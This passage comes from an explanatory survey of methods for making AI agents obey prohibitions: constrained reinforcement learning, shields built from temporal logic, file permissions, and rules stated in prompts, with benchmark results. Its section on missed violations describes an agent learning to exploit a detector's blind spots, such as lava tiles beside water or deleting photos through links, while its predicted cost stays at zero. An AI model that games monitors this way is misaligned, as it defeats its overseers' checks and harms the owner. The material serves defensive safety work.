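Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, do without a multiplier. (Their first author also led the work on HazardWorld.) Each round of their algorithm, PCPO, has two steps:

1. Improve the reward and ignore the cost, but stay close to the current policy. Call the result $\pi'$.
2. Among the policies whose estimated cost is within the budget, find the one nearest to $\pi'$:

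$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\pi} D(\pi,\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{J}_C(\pi) \le d.$$

$D$ measures how much two policies differ, for example in the probabilities they assign to each action. In the lava example, the first step makes the agent more likely to cross, and the second undoes as much of that change as needed to stay within the budget.

PCPO comes with a guarantee, though a loose one. If the present policy meets the budget, the next one exceeds it by at most

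$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ limits the size of the first step, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing the next action with the new policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ is only 0.01, the guarantee allows a cost of 14 over the budget. PCPO did better than this worst case in practice. On four simulated tasks, it averaged about 15% more reward than earlier methods and had less than a third of their violations.

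Later tests of PCPO were less favourable. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) ran it on newer benchmarks with a cost limit of 25, where it often earned high rewards but failed to stay within the limit. They also consider Lagrangian methods very sensitive to their settings. Their own method gives the agent a small incentive to stay under the limit and gradually turns it into a penalty as the cost goes over. When the incentive was weak, their method also broke the limit often.

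The choice between the two methods is mostly practical. The Lagrangian method needs only small changes to a standard training program, so it is a sensible first choice when violations during training do no harm. Projection suits a designer who doesn't want to tune a penalty, and it can directly correct a policy that exceeds the budget. However, it requires calculations with a very large matrix, and even approximate methods only somewhat reduce the computation. Lou and colleagues used the Lagrangian method, while Yang and colleagues trained POLCO with projection and noted that other algorithms would also work.

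### What "never" becomes

The rule "Don't step on the lava" has no exceptions, but both methods limit only the expected discounted cost. An agent that averages 0.1 violations per episode may break the rule in up to one episode in ten. The share can't be higher because the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to relate limits on expected cost to limits on the probability of a violation. If the folder assistant has a one-in-ten chance of a wrongful deletion on each run, and the runs are independent, someone who runs it every day has a 96% chance of at least one wrongful deletion within 30 days.

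Discounting the cost hides even more, because late violations count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 300 counts as only 0.049 of a violation. An agent could delete one wrong file at step 300 and another at step 301 in every job and still meet a discounted budget of 0.1. A designer can avoid this by not discounting the cost. For example, Lou and colleagues' rule for updating the multiplier compares an undiscounted sum of predicted costs with the budget.

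Wachi and colleagues set out stricter formulations. These are the main ones, next to the usual limit on the average:

| Constraint | Promise | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost ≤ $d$ | The average stays within the budget | Enough sampled episodes |
| Probability of any violation ≤ $\xi$ | At most a share $\xi$ of episodes contains a violation | Known dynamics, or a cautious approximation |
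| Total cost ≤ $\xi$ with probability 1 | No episode goes over its budget | A way to track the remaining budget |
| Cost at each step ≤ $\xi$ with probability 1 | No step goes over the limit | Advance knowledge of which actions are safe |

If all the limits are zero, the four constraints allow exactly the same policies, but they differ in how well a training method can enforce them. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) aims to enforce a limit at every step, but its mathematics assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. That is true on the grid but not for a robot that may slip on a wet floor.

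A limit on the probability of a violation can be approximated by a limit on average cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each unsafe state a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe one a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$, where $T+1$ is the number of steps and $\delta$ is now the acceptable probability of a violation. Without discounting, the total cost of an episode is the number of violations minus $\delta$. Keeping the average total at or below zero therefore keeps both the expected number of violations and the probability of any violation at or below $\delta$. This is stricter than necessary. An agent that commits 20 violations in one episode out of 1,000 and none in the others meets a 1% limit on the probability, but its average of 0.02 violations per episode exceeds the 0.01 allowed.

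These promises mostly concern the finished policy. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a designer using deep reinforcement learning typically can't guarantee that the agent will never run a violating policy during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries during training meets the budget. But the budget limits average cost, so a 99% guarantee doesn't mean that 99% of runs are free of violations.

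### False alarms and a timid agent

So far we have assumed that the cost is correct, but a learned detector makes mistakes, and those mistakes affect training. Lou and colleagues measured a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 89.8% for their detector. Suppose an agent breaks the prohibition 10 times in an episode of 300 steps. A detector with those rates would catch 9.8 of the violations on average. Since these make up 89.8% of its reports, it would also raise about 1.1 false alarms over the 290 safe steps, or 0.0038 per safe step.

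If that rate stays the same as the agent improves, the reports change like this:

| True violations | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.80 | 1.11 | 89.8% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 46% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 0% |

Even a perfectly obedient agent appears to commit 1.15 violations per episode, so with a budget of zero, the penalty rises after every round. At a step size of 0.01, it passes 30 after about 2,600 rounds. If a safe corridor beside the lava leads to the key worth 3 points, and walking through it sets off a false alarm one time in ten, a penalty of 30 makes the expected fine equal to the value of the key. At higher penalties, the agent avoids the corridor even though it is allowed to use it.

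How timid the agent becomes depends on where the false alarms occur. If they are equally likely everywhere, the agent can reduce them only by finishing the episode sooner. If they cluster around hazards, the agent keeps its distance from the hazards. Moderate caution is useful, as it apparently was for Lou and colleagues' agents, but too high a penalty can stop the agent from doing its task. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams for simulated StarCraft battles, with casualties as the cost and a learned model to predict them. When they fixed the penalty at five times the level that weighs cost and reward equally, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

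A small positive budget stops the penalty from growing without end. If the designer wants at most 0.1 true violations per episode, the budget for *predicted* violations should be about 1.25, to allow for false alarms. But if the agent learns to avoid the places that cause false alarms, it can commit nearly 1.3 true violations per episode and stay within the budget.

A higher threshold for reporting a violation may be better. If it cut false alarms to a tenth of their current rate and lowered recall to 90%, the obedient agent would have only 0.12 reported violations per episode. The designer should choose the threshold using runs by a fairly obedient agent, because precision measured on a clumsy one is misleadingly high.

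A cap on the multiplier limits the harm from false alarms, but once the penalty reaches the cap, it is fixed again, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) has a softer version for very tight budgets, which replaces the running total of the excess with a running average. In the example, the average would settle at 1.15, while the total would grow by 1.15 each round.

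The designer could also correct the signal that drives the penalty. Shmueli and Shperberg train their policies on predicted costs but set the penalty from costs measured in real episodes. An obedient agent then has a measured cost of zero, and the penalty stops rising. A person or a simulator must count the true violations, at least in a sample of episodes. Accurate counts don't guarantee success. With the same amount of experience, neither their method nor the two older ones they compared it with met a limit of zero casualties.

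### Violations that the detector misses

A recall of 98% means that the detector misses one violation in fifty. If the misses are random, the agent can't exploit them, because it can't tell which step on the lava will go unpunished. But suppose the detector always misses lava tiles next to water. Crossing there brings no penalty, so training the agent to maximize reward will lead it to those tiles. The trained agent might then step on lava three times per episode, always beside water, without the detector catching any of these violations. The 98% figure would no longer apply, because it was measured on an agent that wandered over all kinds of lava.

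A higher penalty makes this worse. It increases the penalty on every route the detector recognises as forbidden, but the missed tiles remain unpenalised because their predicted cost is zero. For the folder sentence, a check on the text of the path has the same flaw. An agent rewarded for freeing disk space can delete large files, including the owner's photos, through links while the predicted cost stays at zero.

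*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a related problem: when an agent's estimates of future cost are too low, dangerous states look safe and attract it. Estimates that are too high in dangerous regions can help keep it out. The paper's remedy is a memory of unsafe states the agent has already visited. Xue and colleagues also prefer to err on the side of caution. If none of the language model's cost functions passes their tests, they choose among the failures by accuracy on known violations and by how close the share of safe observations flagged comes to the intended range. This caution makes missed violations less likely, but it can't be relied on to cover cases that nobody thought of.

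To find such a hole, somebody has to check the *current* policy against the truth. Shmueli and Shperberg's analysis of their learned model supports this, since the gap between predicted and real cost depends on errors averaged over the states that the agent actually visits. An audit can be simple:

1. Pick episodes of the current policy at random, whether or not the detector reported anything.
2. Count the true violations with the simulator, a person or a log of every file's location.
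3. Compare this count with the detector's. A predicted cost that falls while the true one doesn't is the clearest warning.
4. Add the missed cases to the detector's training data, retrain it, and audit again after the policy has adapted.

Checking the highest-reward episodes separately is also worthwhile, because a loophole that raises reward should show up there. The random sample has to be fairly large. If an agent breaks the rule in 10% of its episodes, a random sample of 30 will contain no violations only about 4% of the time. At a rate of 1%, the auditor needs about 300 episodes for a similar chance of catching a violation.

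## Blocking forbidden actions while the agent runs

A shield can stop a forbidden action before the agent takes it, whereas an audit finds the violation only afterward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues took the idea from research on other computer systems and, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), showed how to compute a shield for a learning agent from a temporal logic formula.

### The belt to the lava

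A shield must look more than one tile ahead. In the grid below, the two belt tiles carry the character one tile right at every step, whatever it tries to do.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | floor | floor | floor | water |
| B | start | belt | belt | lava |

B2 looks safe, since there is no lava on it or next to it. But a character that steps onto B2 will be on B3 one step later and in the lava after two. For "don't step on the lava", the method of Alshiekh and colleagues works like this:

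1. Turn the formula $\Box \neg \textit{lava}$ into an automaton, a state machine that follows the run. Here it has a "fine" state and an "error" state, which it enters at the first step on lava and never leaves.
2. Write a model of the surroundings that lists, for each tile and action, every tile where the character could end up. Rewards and anything else that doesn't affect safety can stay out of it.
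3. Combine the two, so that each state of the combined model consists of a tile and a state of the automaton.
4. Compute the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the character can avoid the error forever. Begin with every state that isn't an error. Remove each state in which every action might lead out of the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
5. In each state $s$, allow only the actions that can't lead out of $W$:

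$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ lies in } W\}.$$

Step 4 begins with the seven tiles that have no lava. The first round removes B3, where every action ends in lava, and the second removes B2, where every action ends on B3. The third round removes nothing, so $W$ consists of the top row and the start. The shield therefore blocks "right" on the start tile and "down" on A2, A3 and A4. Checking only the next tile would block "down" on A4 but let the character onto the belt, and no safe action would remain on B3.

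For "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", the combined model has a dry and a wet version of each tile. The shield blocks "right" on the start tile only when the character is dry.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never lets the agent break the formula, and that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both proofs assume that the real environment behaves as the model allows.

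The computation can produce limits that the formula doesn't state. In one of the paper's examples, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, so a valve opened at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100 before it can close. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

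### What a shield does to learning

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or let it choose freely and replace any forbidden choice with an allowed one. Replacement also works with a policy that was already trained without the shield. However, if the shield replaces every forbidden choice during training, the agent has no need to learn which choices are forbidden, so the shield has to stay on afterward.

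In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, staying safe reduced reward little or not at all. One robot had to visit coloured regions in a 9 by 9 grid without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shield took two seconds to compute, and the shielded robot learned faster than the unshielded ones. An unshielded robot with a large penalty for violations never reached the best score. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while one without was still crashing at the end of training. But adding penalties to a shield could do harm. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, robots that were also penalized each time the shield corrected their choice settled on a longer route than necessary.

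### Probabilities, and present tools

The worst-case method blocks an action if there is any chance, however small, that it leads to an unavoidable violation. On a wet floor that could rule out nearly everything. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a program library that can instead work with probabilities. It calculates a risk for each action,

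$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible from state $s'$ onwards. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

Suppose the character slips one tile towards the lava with probability 0.1, whatever it does. Right beside the lava, the risk is about 0.1. One tile further away, the character must slip twice in a row to reach the lava, so the risk is about 0.01, and another tile away it is about 0.001. A lower threshold therefore makes the agent keep a greater distance.

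The threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. An agent that takes 100 actions with a 1% risk each has a 63% chance of ending up in the lava. A designer who wants at most one accident in a hundred runs needs a much lower threshold.

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a grid with slippery tiles, using thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into lava throughout training. In a second grid with a patrolling opponent, the shield assumed the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon reached its goal reliably, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

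With TempestPy, users can attach a shield to a standard training program in a few lines of Python. Previously, they had to read the table of safe actions from a separate tool and connect it by hand. Someone still has to write a model of the agent's surroundings in a special modelling language, except for a family of small grid worlds where the library generates it. TempestPy also has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

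A robot's speed and direction vary continuously, so a shield for it can't list the allowed actions. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) use a shield that adjusts the robot's chosen movement when a deadline in the formula is at risk. Suppose the rule is "don't go more than a minute without visiting the charger", and the charger moves at up to 0.1 metres per second. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, but wind or friction can slow it by 0.2. If the charger is 30 metres away and the full 60 seconds remain, it could be 36 metres away by the deadline, and covering that distance takes 36/0.8 = 45 seconds. The robot can explore for another 15 seconds or so before the shield has to turn it round. This calculation is simple because the robot can immediately move in any direction, and it would be more complicated for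 a car that has to turn first.

### Shields for robots from everyday sentences

All of these shields start from a formula or a precise description of what is unsafe, but *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from the one behind HazardWorld, starts from English. A language model translates each prohibition into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formula. The system joins the formulas with "and" and turns them into an automaton, which tracks the actions of a robot that plans with GPT-4. If the next action would break a rule, the system blocks it, tells the planner in words which rule it would break, and asks for another action. For example, given "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf", the planner first proposed walking to the bedside table, then went to the bookshelf after the error message.

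They tested it on 20 tasks in a simulated household, with one to five constraints at a time. Some tests involved only moving between four rooms, and others also involved handling objects:

| System | Rooms: task done | Rooms: no violation | Objects: task done | Objects: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that doesn't know the constraints | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
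| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

A working monitor could hardly have scored below 100% in this test, because the same automaton both blocked actions and defined what counted as a violation, and the simulator supplied the true position of everything. The more useful results are that the robot still completed 98% of its tasks and that unchecked translations let violations through in 6 to 16% of cases. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten constraints per task, the checked version again had no violations and a 98% completion rate, but the test covered only two tasks.

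The Safety Chip also doesn't compute a winning region. It checks that the next action breaks no rule and that the automaton can still reach an acceptable end, but it doesn't consider what the surroundings might force on the robot later, so it would let our character onto the belt. This limitation matters less for a robot that can always stand still.

A rule such as "do not harm humans" can't become a useful formula until somebody says what could cause harm in a particular building. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) give this job to a language model. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with a few general rules from the designer. The model receives these rules, a description of the robot and its current map, but never the user's request. It then writes formulas about specific actions, such as going to a certain region. When the robot discovers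 a person and adds them to the map, the model can forbid it to drive to that person's location. A second program checks the planner's proposed plan against the formulas and, if the plan breaks them, replaces it with one based on the formulas alone.

In simulations with requests designed to produce harmful plans, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all of them. It didn't interfere with any of the ten harmless tasks, but with so few tasks, its false alarm rate could still be considerable. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second program always enforces the formulas it receives, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. When the model didn't reason step by step before writing a formula, unsafe plans in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

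People may also think of a prohibition only when they see the robot heading for the rug. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to add it while the robot is running. A vision model finds the thing named in the sentence and draws a box round it in the camera image. The program uses the camera's distance readings to project the box onto the floor, and adds that area to the places the robot must not enter. The program then updates the safe set, which contains every position and heading from which the robot can stay out of the forbidden area, even if it drifts in the worst direction. This set is the continuous counterpart of the winning region. The simulated robot couldn't go slower than 0.1 metres per second, so the program had to leave room for turning. To save time, the program starts each update from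 the previous safe set. The robot follows its own plan inside the safe set, and the shield takes over at the edge.

The wording made a large difference. In a living room with a workout corner, "Avoid the floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the correct size, while "Avoid the exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the correct size, covering most of the room. Blocking too much is the safer mistake, though it may leave the robot no way through. The precise instruction is more worrying because at least 17% of the area the person wanted to protect was left open. Updates only add forbidden areas, so the method as described cannot remove a mistaken box or obey "you can go there now".

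### Rules from policy documents

An organisation that runs an agent on websites often has pages of written rules. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) turns such documents into checks on the agent's actions. GPT-4o extracts individual rules and translates them into temporal logic. Further rounds split vague or compound rules into ones that a program can check, and merge duplicates. The system then groups the rules by action, so before an agent deletes data, the system checks only the rules about deleting data. For each of these rules, it uses tools and short programs to find out which conditions are true.

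The rules have weights, because some of the extracted ones are inaccurate and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms. The probability of carrying out the action, given the facts, is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_r \theta_r\, I_r\Big),$$

where $\theta_r$ is the weight of rule $r$, and $I_r$ is 1 if carrying out the action satisfies the rule and 0 if not. The system calculates the probability of not carrying it out in the same way, and allows the action if the first exceeds the second by at least a set margin.

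Suppose the margin is zero and the only rule, "don't delete data without the user's confirmation", has a weight of 2. If the user hasn't confirmed, the probabilities are 0.12 for deleting and 0.88 for not deleting, so the system blocks the deletion. Now add a rule with a weight of 3 that requires the agent to delete expired records. For an unconfirmed deletion of an expired record, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the deletion goes ahead. Letting one rule outweigh another is sensible when two company policies conflict. But, as with a fixed penalty, even a prohibition that the user meant absolutely can be outweighed.

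In tests on six web environments, the system detected 90.1% of the violated rules and had a false alarm rate of 4.8%. It also needed 64.7% fewer calls to commercial language models than earlier methods. The detection rate is good for long documents written for people, but the system still missed about one violated rule in ten, so it can't guarantee that an agent follows the rules.

### Enforcing the folder sentence

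An operating system can enforce "Don't delete files outside this folder" without a policy document or a language model, because it already controls who may change which files. On Linux or a Mac, the owner can run the agent under its own user account, with permission to write in the folder but only to read elsewhere. Deleting a file requires permission to write in the directory that contains it, and emptying a file requires permission to write to the file itself. The agent's account has neither permission outside the folder, so the system blocks both actions.

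The alternative is a small program that receives each of the agent's commands, works out which files it affects and refuses the forbidden ones. The two methods deal with the nine hard cases differently:

| Situation | File permissions | Check on each command |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a desktop file into the trash | Refused | Refused if the check covers moving to the trash |
| Moving a desktop file into the folder | Refused | Whatever the designer decides |
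| Overwriting a desktop file with nothing | Refused | Refused if the check covers overwriting |
| Deleting photos through a link | Refused | Refused if the check follows the link first |
| Deleting its own temporary files | Allowed | Allowed if the check keeps a record of them |
| Running a script that also empties another folder | The script runs, but its deletions there fail | Missed unless the check examines the script |
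| Ignoring another program's planned deletion | Not covered | Not covered |
| Clearing out the downloads folder a week later | Refused until the owner changes the permissions | Refused, or referred to the owner |
| Deleting logs when the disk is full | Refused | Refused, or referred to the owner |

The shared temporary directory normally lets each account delete only its own files, so the agent can delete its own temporary files but not those of other accounts. The script fails because programs that the agent starts run under the agent's account. Account permissions don't stop a program that passes the job to a service with wider permissions, and they don't protect the second copy of a file in a synchronised folder.

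Permissions handle five of the nine cases the way the owner probably wants: the trash, the overwriting, the link, the temporary files and the script. Nobody has to foresee the particular command, because the system checks the real file at the moment of the change. But permissions are also blunt. The agent can't correct a spelling mistake in a document on the desktop, and it gets the same refusal whether it tries to delete family photos or save a database.

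A command check can tell an edit from a deletion and ask the owner about the logs, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. For files without a backup, permissions should set the outer limit on what the agent can do, and a command check should handle questions and exceptions within that limit. Neither can make the agent warn the owner about the other program's plans, because both act only on what the agent tries to do.

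### What the guarantee rests on

A shield enforces the formula it is given, so the translation from everyday language has to be right. The Safety Chip's violations with unchecked formulas and RoboGuard's remaining failures both came from translation. A proof about the formula also can't establish what the speaker meant. File permissions have a milder form of the same problem, since the owner has to decide which folders the agent may write in.

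The shield also needs accurate information about the current state of the environment. In the household tests, the simulator reported whether the fridge was open. A real robot has to detect this with its sensors, and RoboGuard depends on an accurate map. If the camera fails to recognise the lava, the shield will let the character walk into it, even if the formula and automaton are correct. The folder is an easier case because the operating system records where each file is.

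Finally, the model of the surroundings has to include everything that could happen. If the person who models our grid treats the belt as ordinary floor, B2 and B3 stay in the winning region and the proof of safety succeeds, but the character still burns. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield guarantees safety only in surroundings that fit the model, so an event that the model had ruled out counts as a win for the agent, and the shield stops restricting its actions from then on. A designer would do better to make the agent stop and call for help at that point.

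Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, considers this dependence the main obstacle to using such methods in open environments, where they either assume an accurate model or fail to scale. A model that the agent learns itself may be wrong in exactly the places the agent rarely visits. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its learned model predicts to be safe, but forklifts it has never seen use the same route. He proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has enough data about them.

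### Shield or trained cost?

Training an agent with a cost function limits violations only on average, and mostly after training. A shield prevents them from the first step onward if its formula, sensors and model are correct. If the model includes probabilities, the shield guarantees only a limit on the risk of a violation, which the designer can still calculate before the agent acts.

It is harder to say whether shields or penalties lose more reward. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in Alshiekh and colleagues' four test domains, partly because they wasted no time on disasters, but those tests had accurate models. If the model is overcautious or the forbidden area is too large, a shield blocks harmless routes completely, while a moderate penalty only discourages the agent from using them. An agent trained with a penalty also learns to plan around the prohibition, whereas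 one that gets a shield only after training may keep trying the same blocked action. For this reason, the Safety Chip sends the planner an explanation when it blocks an action.

The main work in building a shield is modeling the environment, which a trained cost doesn't require. Even the water tank, which has only a level and a valve, needed a combined model with 602 states. Nobody can list the states for a robot that works from camera images in a crowded kitchen, so a trained cost may be the only practical choice there. A shield can still run alongside it to enforce the few rules that somebody can model, such as a speed limit or a closed door.

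## When the prohibition stands only in the prompt

Many agents built on language models have neither a shield nor a trained cost. The user's sentence goes into the prompt, the text the model receives before it chooses an action. This method takes by far the least work, since nobody has to write a cost function, collect labels or model the surroundings, and the user can word the prohibition in any way. But nothing else enforces the prohibition, so whether the agent obeys depends entirely on what the model produces next.

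Researchers have tested this mostly on household planners, language models that turn a task such as "cook noodles" into a series of actions for a simulated robot. The results vary widely. In one paper, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, acted safely in 19% of the tasks in one group and 90% of those in another, in large part because the instructions in the second group stated the rule.

### Missing a hazard and breaking a rule

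A robot told to turn on a microwave may do so without noticing the cat inside. Another robot may do so even though its prompt says never to run the microwave with an animal in it. The outcome for the cat is the same, but only the second robot has broken a stated prohibition. Adding that prohibition to the prompt might have stopped the first robot, but the second robot's prompt already included it.

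Safety benchmarks often combine the two failures in a single score, so it matters what each benchmark tells the planner. Of five benchmarks for robot planners from 2025 and 2026, two include tasks that state the rule in writing: *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *SafeMind* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025). *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the planner at most a list of general kinds of danger. In *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the planner has to deal with any hazard it meets without being told which hazards are present. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does not state the dangers, but its task descriptions contain the facts needed to infer them, such as that a child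 is near the table.

### The same tasks with the rule written out

IS-Bench is the most useful of the five for judging the effect of a written rule, because it gives planners the same tasks under three prompts. It has 161 tasks with 388 hazards in a physics simulator. At each step, the planner receives pictures of the scene from several cameras, a list of objects and a record of its past actions, then picks one of 18 kinds of action, such as opening or wiping something.

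The simulator checks each safety condition at the moment it matters. If a plate is dirty, the robot has to wipe it before putting an apple on it. A robot that wipes the plate afterwards fails, even though the kitchen looks the same at the end.

The prompts differ in how much they tell the planner:

1. A general reminder to consider potential hazards.
2. An instruction to list the risks first and then plan around them.
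3. The safety conditions for this particular task, with an instruction to meet them.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks the planner completed, and the second is the percentage it completed without breaking a condition.

| Model | General reminder | List the risks first | Conditions written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
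| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5 / 33.8 | 67.5 / 40.0 | 76.3 / 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 / 27.3 | 49.1 / 29.8 | 57.1 / 45.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5 / 22.5 | 22.5 / 13.8 | 30.0 / 15.0 |

Writing out the conditions in the prompt roughly doubled the share of tasks that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed safely. GPT-4o broke a condition in 58% of the tasks it completed with only the reminder, and in 11% with the conditions written out. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that share fell from 49% to 21%.

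The written conditions affected task completion differently across models. GPT-4o's completion rate fell by 5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 12.5, while Claude completed more tasks than before. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model in the table, completed about half as many tasks as before and also completed fewer of them safely.

Asking for caution in general worked less well than stating the rule. When GPT-4o had to list the risks first, it completed a third fewer tasks, and its share of safe completions stayed the same. Presumably a planner that has to identify the risks itself spends effort on irrelevant ones and still misses some that matter.

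However, about three quarters of these conditions are duties that follow an action, such as turning the stove off after using it, rather than prohibitions. Lu and colleagues even told the model that drafted their safety guidelines to write "Please do" rather than "Do not". The remaining quarter must hold before a risky action and do amount to prohibitions, for example "don't turn on the burner while there is oil next to it".

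The written conditions made the most difference for this last group. GPT-4o met 17% of them with the general reminder, 45% when it listed the risks itself, and 94% when it had the conditions in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 30% to 63% to 100%. However, the percentages suggest that each of these scores rests on only about 34 cases. A planner that failed 8% of the time would still get through 34 cases without a mistake about once in 17 attempts.

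The score also counts only the conditions that the robot's actions make relevant. A robot that never goes near the burner can't break the rule about the oil. One of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, also met 100% of the written conditions of this kind but completed fewer than 2% of its tasks.

The prompt also contained the conditions for the task at hand, but an owner is more likely to say "don't start a fire" and leave the robot to work out that this applies to the oil bottle. The results with written conditions are therefore close to a best case.

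### A rule inside the instruction

In *SafeMind*, 750 of the 5,558 test samples state a rule in the instruction, for example that the robot must pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. Each sample includes a computer-generated picture of the scene. GPT-4 judges whether the plan keeps the rule and completes the task.

The seven models kept the stated rule in 59% to 91% of these tasks. In another group of tasks, where the danger was visible in the picture but nobody mentioned it, as with the cat in the microwave, they acted safely in only 10% to 29%. This gap doesn't measure the effect of stating a rule, because the two groups also require different skills, such as noticing a cat or counting steps. Nobody tested the 750 tasks without the rule, so how much the rule reduced task completion is unknown. The reduction can't have been large for GPT-4o, which completed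 97% of them.

*SafeMind* divides its rules into three types. A factual rule, such as "don't step on the lava", describes a state that must hold throughout. A causal rule, such as "do not visit the lava before visiting the water", fixes an order. A temporal rule, such as the one for the oil, sets a time window. Every planner did worst on the temporal rules, apparently because language models often miscount steps. Since the 750 tasks concentrate on time windows, the overall scores may understate how well the models would obey a plain prohibition.

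The program around the model also made a large difference. Developers often place a language model inside a planning program that splits up the task, writes the plan as code or separates planning from execution. These are the results for GPT-4o on the tasks with a stated rule:

| Planning program | Rule kept | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 96.8% |
| Plan-and-Act | 82.9% | 99.2% |
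| ReAct | 82.0% | 98.6% |
| LLM-Planner | 80.9% | 98.8% |
| ProgPrompt | 58.9% | 87.3% |
| MLDT | 37.6% | 87.5% |
| SafeMindAgent | 92.5% | 98.3% |

The same model followed nine out of ten rules on its own but fewer than four out of ten inside MLDT. MLDT breaks a task into smaller goals and plans each separately, so both plans can miss a rule that links the stove to the oil. A developer who has tested only the model on its own therefore knows little about how well the finished agent will follow rules.

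The last program in the table, the paper's own, looks up written rules such as "Do not place electronic devices near water", passes the relevant ones to the planner, and checks the plan and the actions. In tasks where nobody mentioned the danger, it raised the share of safe behaviour to 73%, compared with 42% for the best of the other programs, and completed about as many tasks. The biggest gains came from the two parts that look up rules. But the rules came from 300 tasks in the same benchmark, which gave the program an advantage over the others.

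### A list of dangers

Huang and colleagues tried an instruction between a vague reminder and a specific rule. In the prompt, they listed kinds of danger, including fires, spoiled food, sharp objects left lying around and leaking taps, and told the planner to avoid them. People then judged the resulting plans.

With GPT-4 as the planner, the share of unsafe plans fell by roughly a quarter, from 16.3% to 11.6% in one simulated household and from 19.8% to 15.5% in another. It fell less when the planner also received well-chosen examples of similar tasks, from 15.5% to 14.3% and from 15.9% to 14.3%. The paper gives no completion rates for this prompt, so it is unclear how much the prompt reduced task completion, if at all.

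The planners also rated their confidence in each action, and the ratings for the unsafe plans averaged over 85%. An agent that asked its owner for help only when its confidence rating was low would seldom have asked before doing something dangerous.

Most of the violations Huang and colleagues counted were dangers that remained at the end of the task, such as a stove left on. These are easy to miss because the requested meal is ready and nothing in the task calls for another step. A prohibition such as the folder sentence is different because a single wrong command breaks it immediately.

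### Do larger and newer models do better?

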